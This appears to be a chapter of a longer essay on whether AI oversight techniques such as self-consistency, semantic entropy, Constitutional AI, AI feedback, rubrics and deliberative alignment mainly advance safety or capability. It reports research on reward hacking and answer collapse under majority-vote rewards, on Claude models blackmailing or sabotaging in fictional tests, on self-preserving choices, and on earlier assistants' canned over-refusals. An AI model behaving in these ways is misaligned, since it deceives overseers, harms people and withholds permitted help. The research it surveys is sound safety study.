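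These gains required no training or human labels. Five or ten attempts usually produced most of the improvement. A much smaller model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. The method works only where answers have a fixed form that a program can count.

### What a vote amplifies

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of three independent attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

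0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2%.

With 41 attempts, the figures are about 90% and 10%. Voting therefore amplifies whatever the model already favours, including its mistakes.

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can win the vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a 2026 textbook, points out that a model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are scattered. If the other 70% is spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets only 7%. But if 35% of the attempts misread the question in the same way, the answer based on that misreading wins, and adding more attempts makes that result more certain. Human voters may correct each other's blind spots, but these attempts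 all come from the same model and share its blind spots.

### The gain in training compute

Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for Minerva, the Google model that had extra training on cleaned scientific text. On two sets of hard mathematics problems, they estimated a gain of more than 67 from the extra training alone and more than 2,000 with voting added. The first figure has a direct basis, because a Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a plain PaLM with 540 billion. The second appears to come from a fitted curve, and the curves gave some strange results. Voting raised the estimate from 1,700 to 1.2 million on one of the hard sets, but only from 5 to 6 on GSM8K. The small increase on GSM8K is surprising, because voting had added 18 points to PaLM's score on the same benchmark.

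Voting also made each answer to these mathematics problems at least 64 times as expensive. A developer pays for pretraining once but pays for voting every time someone asks a question, so a gain of 2,000 is much less than a 2,000-fold saving. Even so, anyone with access to a model could use voting to get a large capability gain immediately.

### Agreement as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues also found that, on GSM8K, the share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer was a good predictor of whether that answer was right. The model's own probabilities were a poor predictor because it assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions. Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign of the model's uncertainty. They made this point only in passing, in a paper about accuracy, but the later oversight uses are based on it.

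*SelfCheckGPT*, a 2023 paper, applied the idea to detecting invented facts in longer texts. The method compares several responses to the same request. A model that has learned about a subject should give similar facts each time, while made-up details should vary and contradict each other. The method needs no database of facts or access to the model's internals. On articles written by GPT-3, it detected false statements better than methods that use the model's token probabilities.

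Counting agreement is harder when answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's the capital of France" may mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in Nature by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), deals with this by measuring uncertainty over meanings. A language model first sorts the sampled answers into groups that imply one another. The semantic entropy is then

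H = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight mean one thing and two another, it is 0.50, and if they split evenly into five groups, it is 1.61 (using natural logarithms). According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, high semantic entropy was consistently better at identifying errors than token-level confidence. Models that answered only when it was low were also more accurate.

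The method misses errors that a model makes consistently, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another attempt would probably give a different one. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten, which gives an entropy of 0.

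One response is to vary more than the random choices. *SAC3*, another 2023 paper, rewords the question and also puts it to a second model. In its example about 3,691, which is prime, the second model's answer that the only factors are 1 and the number itself contradicts the first model's answer. This method can catch errors that one model makes every time, though two models trained on similar text may still make the same error.

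Related checks can find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2035, a supervisor can tell that it has made a mistake without waiting for either date. But passing such a test proves little about the forecasts' accuracy, because they can be consistent and still badly wrong.

### Agreement as a reward

From 2022, researchers fine-tuned models on solutions that reached the majority answer, and in 2025 they began using agreement with the majority as a reward in reinforcement learning. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model a benchmark's questions without the answers. The model tried each question 64 times, and an attempt received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority answer and 0 if it didn't.

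Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME in single attempts, but its score on the GPQA science questions fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. A Llama model of similar size improved from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME, and one Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero. But *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) tested seven models on five benchmarks and found that training on the majority vote added an average of 20.4 points. The paper's own method, which can sometimes recover a correct answer that only a minority of attempts gave, added 21.7.

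Surprisingly, this works on AIME, even though the Qwen model's majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions at the start. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit". Suppose that, in ten attempts, two give the same wrong answer, one is right and the other seven are all wrong in different ways. The vote picks the wrong answer, but the seven scattered errors still correctly get a reward of 0, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. On AIME, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start. That figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because when the vote picks a wrong answer, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the conditions under which this kind of training works as still unsettled.

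Repeated training also compounds the effect of voting. In a simplified version of the question with two answers, suppose each round of training makes a single attempt as accurate as a vote of three was in the previous round. Over four rounds, a model that starts out correct 60% of the time rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, while one that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general proof that training on the majority answer pushes the probability of the initially favoured answer towards 1, whether or not it is right.

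### Collapse

A model can also raise the agreement among its answers without solving anything. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on about 17,000 competition problems with a majority-vote reward. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers. After 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy peaked at about 75% of what the other model eventually reached, then collapsed as its reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write more or less random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

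This is the best possible strategy when the reward depends only on agreement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a stranger version, in which a small model trained on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose and then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a question about a spinning wheel. Every attempt ended with 0, so all of them received full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that had collapsed on mathematics in this way did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge, which suggests that they had learned what to put in the answer box to get the reward and had lost little of their underlying ability.

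Shafayat and colleagues could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but choosing when to stop required a small set of problems with known answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with several rewards based on a model's confidence and found the same rise and fall in all of them. The timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its accuracy, and less on engineering choices. Training on small sets of questions was safer. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites stable training with 128 problems or fewer and consistent reward hacking with 512 or more. Its explanation is that a change that pushes all answers the same way earns reward on every problem at once, while learning to solve one problem earns reward only on that problem.

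Better engineering can reduce some of these failures, but it can't remove the main one, which is that the model's most likely answer may be wrong. Sampling more answers only gives a more accurate estimate of which answer is most likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that whether that answer is correct generally can't be determined without outside supervision.

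### Training an assistant without human labels

The most ambitious use of consistency for safety came from Anthropic. Jiaxin Wen, who had earlier led the study of raters misled by RLHF, wanted a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge reliably. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false and searched for the labels with the highest value of

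α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours labels that all follow a single concept the model already understands. The second rules out some cheap solutions. When comparing pairs of responses, for example, a model could make every label predictable by calling every claim true, but then A would be better than B and B better than A.

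Models fine-tuned on these labels did almost as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones, scoring 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA and 77.0% against 78.1% at judging solutions to GSM8K problems. At judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, they beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels by 68.0% to 65.5%. The group was so suspicious of the results that one member repeated them with separate code.

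Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The judge was another Anthropic reward model, so the test measured agreement with the company's existing standards.

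*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) traces the supervision to pretraining, where the model learned human concepts from human text. This limits the method to concepts that stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, their method predicted which poems this person would like no better than guessing. They still want humans to write the principles and check that the model has understood them.

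Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including one of Wen's co-authors, later tested several unsupervised techniques on less convenient data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). One technique was a relative of Wen's that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. When the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

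A test closer to real oversight required the methods to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones. At least 99% of the training examples were safe, as would probably be the case in practice. None of the fully unsupervised methods ranked a malicious command above a safe one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The best result, 87%, came from a method trained on true labels for a much easier task. Canavan and colleagues worry most that such failures would go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no answers to check against.

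### Separating the two effects

Self-consistency has mostly improved capability. It raised scores on reasoning tests by a large margin when it was introduced, and using it as a reward made small models much better at mathematics without labelled answers.

The safety gain is smaller but real. Semantic entropy and similar checks help people see which answers to distrust without changing the model, and they work better than using the model's token probabilities as a measure of confidence. But they mainly catch errors that come from the model's uncertainty. A deceptive model could give the same false answer every time, and the agreement would make that answer look more reliable.

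Like other warning signals, agreement among a model's answers loses its value once developers train on it. In Shafayat's experiment, agreement was close to its highest when accuracy had collapsed, so anyone using it to measure confidence would have put high trust in an unreliable model.

Wen's method is harder to classify as safety or capability. It was designed for alignment, and the assistant trained with it scored higher on safety than the one trained on human labels. But the method also draws out whatever skills a model has, including some that people lack. In one test it identified the sex of a blog's author about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. So far, it is better evidence that models can be trained without human labels than that people can trust the resulting models.

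## Constitutional methods: written principles and feedback from AI

Even Wen's method, which trains an assistant without human labels, leaves people to write the principles. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, has a model apply written principles. Developers use the principles to state what behaviour they want, and AI feedback is a cheap way to judge whether a response meets them. These two ideas later spread separately. Developers now use AI feedback to improve models at many kinds of tasks, while written principles have stayed closer to their original purpose of making models safer.

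### How Constitutional AI works

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, began with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful and nothing else, so it usually went along with harmful requests. The group wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm and had the model correct itself. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and went through these steps:

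1. The model answered, recommending an app for the job.
2. An instruction based on one of the principles asked the model how its answer was harmful, unethical or illegal. The model wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another instruction asked for a rewrite without the harmful content. The new answer advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.
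4. The model repeated the critique and the rewrite with other principles, chosen at random, for four revisions in all.
5. The researchers attached the revised answers to the original prompt, as if the model had given them straight away, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model stayed useful.

They did this for 182,831 prompts. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them and a model wrote the rest.

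The second stage works like RLHF, except that a model decides which of two responses is less harmful. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers the wifi prompt twice. Answer A is a one-line refusal, while answer B explains the privacy problem and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password. A "feedback model" reads both, along with a principle such as one asking which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. In an invented case, it gives option A a probability of 0.16 and option B a probability of 0.64. The label is then

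P(B is better) = 0.64 / (0.16 + 0.64) = 0.8.

A reward model fits this label best when it scores B above A by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like B more likely.

The group also let the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing. It then nearly always assigned probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A label of 98% corresponds to a gap of 3.9 points between the two responses' scores, and models trained on such labels learned to give extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap at about 0.4 points, worked better.

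Anthropic replaced only the human labels for harm. The reward model still trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of the total.

### Results against RLHF

Crowdworkers conversed with pairs of models and picked the better answer to each message. They judged the constitutional models clearly less harmful than models trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The constitutional models were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Having the feedback model reason before giving feedback made the final assistant slightly less harmful and slightly less helpful.

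Anthropic's earlier RLHF assistant often answered sensitive questions with a canned refusal, and could keep refusing for the rest of the conversation. The constitutional model almost never did this, and usually explained its objections instead.

Part of this advantage, though, comes from a change in how crowdworkers were told to judge answers. The human labels for harm were collected when crowdworkers tended to reward evasive answers. For the new comparison, Anthropic told them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The RLHF model was therefore tested against a different standard from the one used to train it. The results show that AI labels can produce a less harmful assistant, but not that they beat human labels collected under the same instructions.

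A commenter on the Alignment Forum's page for *Constitutional AI* raised a different objection, that the abstract describes a "harmless but nonevasive" assistant while the experiments show only higher scores on both measures. The crowdworkers' scores do only compare models with each other. But the group also trained a model to rate harm on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, and used it to rate answers to 64 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. By this rating, the constitutional models became less harmful during training, which is evidence of real improvement, though a lower score on 64 prompts doesn't establish that an assistant is harmless.

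In the experiments, using more principles didn't noticeably change the harmlessness scores of the revised answers. For large models, writing a critique before the revision made almost no difference either, and the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. The wording of the principles seemed to matter more. With too much training, models became preachy or added stock phrases telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Principles that discouraged overreaction appeared to help, although the group judged this by reading samples.

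On 438 test comparisons, larger models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless answer, and writing out their reasoning helped them further. Bai and colleagues expected models larger than 52 billion parameters to match reward models trained on several hundred thousand human comparisons. As models become more capable, their feedback improves, which makes the same constitution easier to enforce.

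### AI raters and human raters

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) ran the direct comparison that Anthropic's experiment lacked. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, they trained small PaLM 2 models on the same pairs of responses, labelled either by people or by the largest PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators then judged the results.

| Task | What evaluators measured | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
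| Summaries | How often they preferred it to the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue | How often they preferred it to the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue | Share of responses they rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks weren't statistically significant. On the harmless dialogue task, 64% of the starting model's responses were harmless, so AI feedback doubled the improvement. But evaluators rated those responses only for harm, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%.

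Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. On summaries, the AI labels matched the human choice 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. On harmlessness, they matched it about 70% of the time. Averaging over several sampled chains of reasoning, as in self-consistency, reduced agreement, although Bai's group had found that it helped slightly.

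Elaborate principles in the labelling prompt also made little difference to AI feedback. One version of the prompt was essentially a question about which response was better, while another gave detailed instructions like those for human raters. The detailed version raised agreement with people by 1.3 points on summaries and 0.7 on harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 on helpfulness. For tasks the model already handles well, a developer can get most of the benefit without writing anything like a constitution.

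Feedback from a large model might simply transfer that model's skill to a smaller one, so the group also tested a labeller of the same size as the model in training. Evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another experiment, a model directly scored the responses of an exact copy of itself during reinforcement learning, and evaluators preferred the trained copy's helpful dialogue 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve at a task using only its own judgement of its attempts, at least for one round.

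### Models that reward themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model over several rounds. They first gave it 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers. The model then produced its own training data. For each new prompt, it wrote four answers, graded each one out of 5 three times and averaged the grades. The answers with the highest and lowest averages became a preference pair.

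The group trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It used 3,964 pairs to train the second version, which then generated 6,942 pairs to train the third.

| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings of two answers | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: human examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
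| 2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 57.7% |

The third version beat Claude 2 and an earlier GPT-4 on this leaderboard. It had also become a slightly better judge, even though its new training data contained no examples of grading.

The win rates probably overstate the improvement. GPT-4 judged the answers, and language-model judges tend to favour long ones. The model's answers more than doubled in length between the first and third versions. Human judges also preferred the later versions, but they were the researchers themselves, judging 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. As with InstructGPT, the answers became more appealing while scores on mathematics and other standard tests stayed flat or fell.

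*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) confirms that early versions of this approach did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead. The judge may also stop improving while the model it trains keeps learning to get higher scores from it, which leads to reward hacking, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). One response, called meta-rewarding, has the model also judge its own judgements and train on the results, similar to DeepSeek's use of a meta-verifier for proofs.

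Yuan and colleagues left safety evaluation for later work. They suggested that a model that becomes a better judge might also catch more difficult safety problems. That is possible, but a model that grades itself may miss the same problems in every round. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, explain why shared weaknesses matter. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10%. A company that uses one family of models to write answers, grade them and monitor the product may have fewer independent safeguards than it appears to.

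### Rubrics as rewards

AI feedback started as a substitute for human preference labels. Lambert describes how developers then used the same model judges to evaluate models, and more recently to supply rewards for tasks that no program can check. For these tasks, they often write a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the basic formula:

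r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if a model judge decides that the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single criterion that a program can check, this is the ordinary verifiable reward.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the problem too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and one about avoiding a common mistake (0.9), for a total of 5.3. Suppose a model applies the formula and uses the patient's data correctly, but recommends all 780 units. It meets one essential and one important criterion, so its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. An exact check of the dose would give it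 0, the same as an answer that showed no medical knowledge.

Researchers at the data company Scale AI had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by reference answers. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, by reinforcement learning. In the best version, the judge model received the rubric but gave a single overall score. This method raised results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria from doctors, and by 7% on the GPQA science questions, compared with using a judge that had no rubric. These are relative gains, so the increases in percentage points were smaller.

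A further experiment trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

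Most of the improvement over the plain judge came from giving it the reference answer. Turning that answer into a rubric added about four points. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer scored barely higher than a judge with the answer and no rubric, so the method still relied on someone knowing what a good answer looks like. In the main HealthBench comparison, the same model, GPT-4o mini, supplied the training reward and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have fixed answers.

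HealthBench measures safety and helpfulness together, so a higher score could reflect an improvement in either. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria about dangerous or common mistakes from the training rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%, which suggests that the gain wasn't mainly in safety. They suspect these criteria were too vague to help because the models that wrote them are bad at predicting which mistakes matter.

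Leading developers soon adopted the approach. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open model from China's Moonshot AI, describes reinforcement learning that combines verifiable rewards with rubrics the model uses to critique its own outputs. On Kimi's website, the company gives writing a research report as an example of a task without a verifiable reward. The company also had a model judge simulated agents' work against rubrics and kept the best attempts as training data. Without extended reasoning, Kimi K2 scored 75.1% on the hardest GPQA questions and 49.5% on the 2025 AIME. Pretraining and verifiable rewards also contributed, so these scores don't measure what the rubrics added.

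*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites better results from combining rubrics with verifiable rewards than from using either alone. It also describes mathematics rubrics that penalise unsound steps that a check of the final answer would miss. These rubrics are a form of process supervision. Applying them to the private reasoning that monitors read would carry the risk that Google's accidental penalty exposed.

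A rubric is much like a constitution for a single question. Its effect on a model depends largely on what developers ask the judge to look for, as with the human comparisons in RLHF.

### Written rules in reasoning and in filters

Two later methods use written rules specifically for safety. One is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models. It teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. In the 2022 method, models read the principles while revising and comparing answers, but the finished assistant was trained only on the results. With deliberative alignment, the assistant learns the rules themselves, so it can work out how they apply to requests its training didn't cover.

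In deliberative alignment, OpenAI first has a model answer prompts that include the relevant policy, and a judge keeps the answers that follow it best. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on those answers and the reasoning behind them, with the policy removed from the prompt so that the model has to recall it. During reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy scores the answers but doesn't see the reasoning, because OpenAI didn't want to train the model to write deceptive reasoning. OpenAI found that its models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests. Refusing more of everything can't produce both results, so this is good evidence of a safety gain. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) lists deliberative alignment and Constitutional AI among the training methods now common at leading companies.

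Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from 2025, are separate models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs, leaving the assistant itself unchanged. A constitution lists the kinds of content to allow and block, and language models use it to generate large numbers of training examples for the classifiers. In Anthropic's measurements on its own service, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and running the system took 23.7% more computation.

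In Leike's terms, that is a performance tax of about 24%, plus a small loss of usefulness. Nobody would accept that to get a more capable assistant, so constitutional classifiers are the clearest case so far of a technique whose value is almost entirely in safety. A developer with no interest in safety has good reason to leave them out.

### Anthropic's constitution

By 2026, Anthropic's list of principles had grown into a long essay. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, several of which contributed to the text. The document has about 20,000 words, according to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), and Anthropic uses it in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

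Anthropic has measured some of the effects. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of the Claude 4 models in fictional tests. In one test, a model working through a company's emails learned that someone planned to shut it down and that this person was having an affair. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail. They attribute the failure to safety training that consisted mostly of conversations and included almost no tasks in which the model could act by using tools.

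The group generated documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, then trained a model on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents resembled the test. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

Other experiments compared different kinds of example conversations. The last column shows the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

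| Added training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in situations like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explicit ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set while using about 1/28 as much data, even though the AI in them never faces a temptation of its own. They also improved the model's behaviour more in a broader automated assessment, so the benefit wasn't limited to situations like the test.

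To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the group skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of 1%. The step closely resembles the 2022 revision stage, but with a longer document and a much stronger model. Written principles therefore seem to have little effect unless something applies them carefully to individual cases, as a capable AI did here.

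These are safety gains by the standard used for the other techniques, because Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of the same model on a specific behaviour. But the tests are artificial, and the researchers can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

### Alignment pretraining

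Anthropic's document training suggests that a model's behaviour partly reflects what it has read about AI. Tice's group tested this from the start of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, and varied only the material about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was extra documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well.

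The test described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or self-preservation. The model chose the harmful action 45% of the time with ordinary text and 9% of the time with the extra documents. On questions about situations the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most text about AI lowered the 45% rate only to 31%, and adding stories about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

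Choosing at random would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the good action. The extra documents made that preference strong, which is different from correcting a settled tendency to misbehave. The gap remained, at 34% against 9%, after identical fine-tuning and preference training and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

Tice and colleagues also found that average scores on seven standard capability tests fell by two to four percentage points, depending on when the documents were added to training. The model trained on them throughout dropped from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing gives 50%. Models given them only near the end of training lost less on PIQA and did slightly better in grade-school mathematics, but dropped six points on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Each version was trained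 only once, so some of these changes may be chance.

This is a small, positive alignment tax. Capability fell slightly, so there is no sign that the safety gain came from greater capability. However, the models are far weaker than current commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

### A separate answer for each part

AI feedback has mostly advanced capability. It matched human feedback on summaries and helpful dialogue at less than a tenth of the cost, and let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks without checkable answers. The largest measured gains are in how much judges like the answers, so they are easy to overstate. AI feedback can also make models safer, as it did in Lee's test of harmless dialogue, but only when someone instructs the judge to look for harm.

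Written principles have mostly advanced safety. They have measurably reduced harmful and evasive responses, as well as misconduct in artificial tests, while slightly reducing measured capability. The main exception is that a model is also more useful when it explains its objections or refuses fewer harmless requests. The evidence comes largely from the companies that use the methods, and Anthropic's first comparison with RLHF favoured its new model.

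Developers can use AI feedback without safety principles, as self-rewarding models and most rubrics show, but applying safety principles without AI feedback is much harder. Anthropic relied on a model to produce 182,831 labels based on its 16 principles, and on model-written examples for its classifiers. Its long constitution worked far better once Claude had rewritten the training answers to fit it. The safety gains from written principles have therefore depended on the same cheap AI judgement that made AI feedback useful for capability.

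## Why the division is hard to establish after the fact

Written principles and AI feedback achieved more together than either did alone, and so did RLHF and large models. When a result depends on two things, there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them. Even a perfect measurement of a technique's effect on a model would not show how soon someone else would have discovered the technique. The surviving evidence is also uneven, because capability gains are easier to record than harms that never happened.

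### Ingredients that need each other

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is worth 100 if its developers use both scaling (larger models and more data) and RLHF. Scaling alone is worth 40. RLHF alone is worth 0, because a tiny model has no useful ability for it to bring out. Removing RLHF from the chatbot therefore lowers its value by 60, and removing scaling lowers it by 100. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 160, so they can't be shares of 100.

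The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, produces shares that do add up. It takes every order in which someone could add the ingredients and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Scaling adds | RLHF adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling first | 40 | 60 |
| RLHF first | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

*Shapley values* (2019), an essay that recommends the rule for dividing credit among charities and donors, lists the rule's assumptions. The shares must add up to the total. Ingredients that make the same difference get the same share, and one that never makes any difference gets nothing. If two separate projects are combined, each ingredient's share is the sum of its shares in the two. Only one rule meets all these conditions, and it ignores which ingredient came first.

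The answer still depends on what counts as one ingredient. If scaling is split into chips and data, each useless without the other, RLHF's share drops from 30 to 20 even though RLHF hasn't changed. In a similar case from the 2019 essay, a charity's reminders persuade more people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one body, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

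Shapley values also don't show what would have happened without a given contribution. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so the rule gives each half the credit, but the world would have had calculus if only one of them had invented it. For someone deciding in 2017 whether to work on RLHF, with other people scaling up models anyway, the relevant figure in the chatbot example is 60 if nothing could replace RLHF. It is 0 if training on good dialogues would have worked just as well, as Christiano later argued. The Shapley share of 30 matches neither figure. It is a reasonable way to divide credit, but half its weight comes from an imaginary history in which RLHF arrived before large models.

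*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tried this kind of division on real data. It used Shapley values to divide up the improvement in text prediction across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and attributed 60–95% of it to more computation and 5–40% to better algorithms. The share for algorithms was about 41% between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, but only 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. The estimates are uncertain partly because better algorithms and bigger models tended to arrive together.

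That case was fairly easy because it had one measure of success and published figures for the main inputs. Even so, Ho and colleagues say their method can't give reliable estimates for individual innovations, and it covers only pretraining. The five oversight techniques are applied after pretraining, and dividing their effects between safety and capability also requires a measure of safety.

Techniques can also overlap, so that they achieve less together than their separate effects suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured several improvements to small language models one at a time. Multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computation, but the actual saving from combining the improvements was only 7.9-fold. Davidson and colleagues left open how much their techniques would achieve together, so it would be a mistake to multiply their figures for RLHF, step-level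 checking and voting.

The size of a measured gain also depends on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency advantage over an older type of network grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3 likewise shrank when GPT-3 had a good prompt. Someone who wants RLHF to look important can choose the weaker baseline without stating anything false.

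### How much sooner a technique arrived

If someone else would have found a technique anyway, the original work only made it available sooner. That work can bring forward the technique's capability effects and its safety effects by different amounts of time, so a technique that appears to have mainly helped one can turn out to have mainly helped the other.

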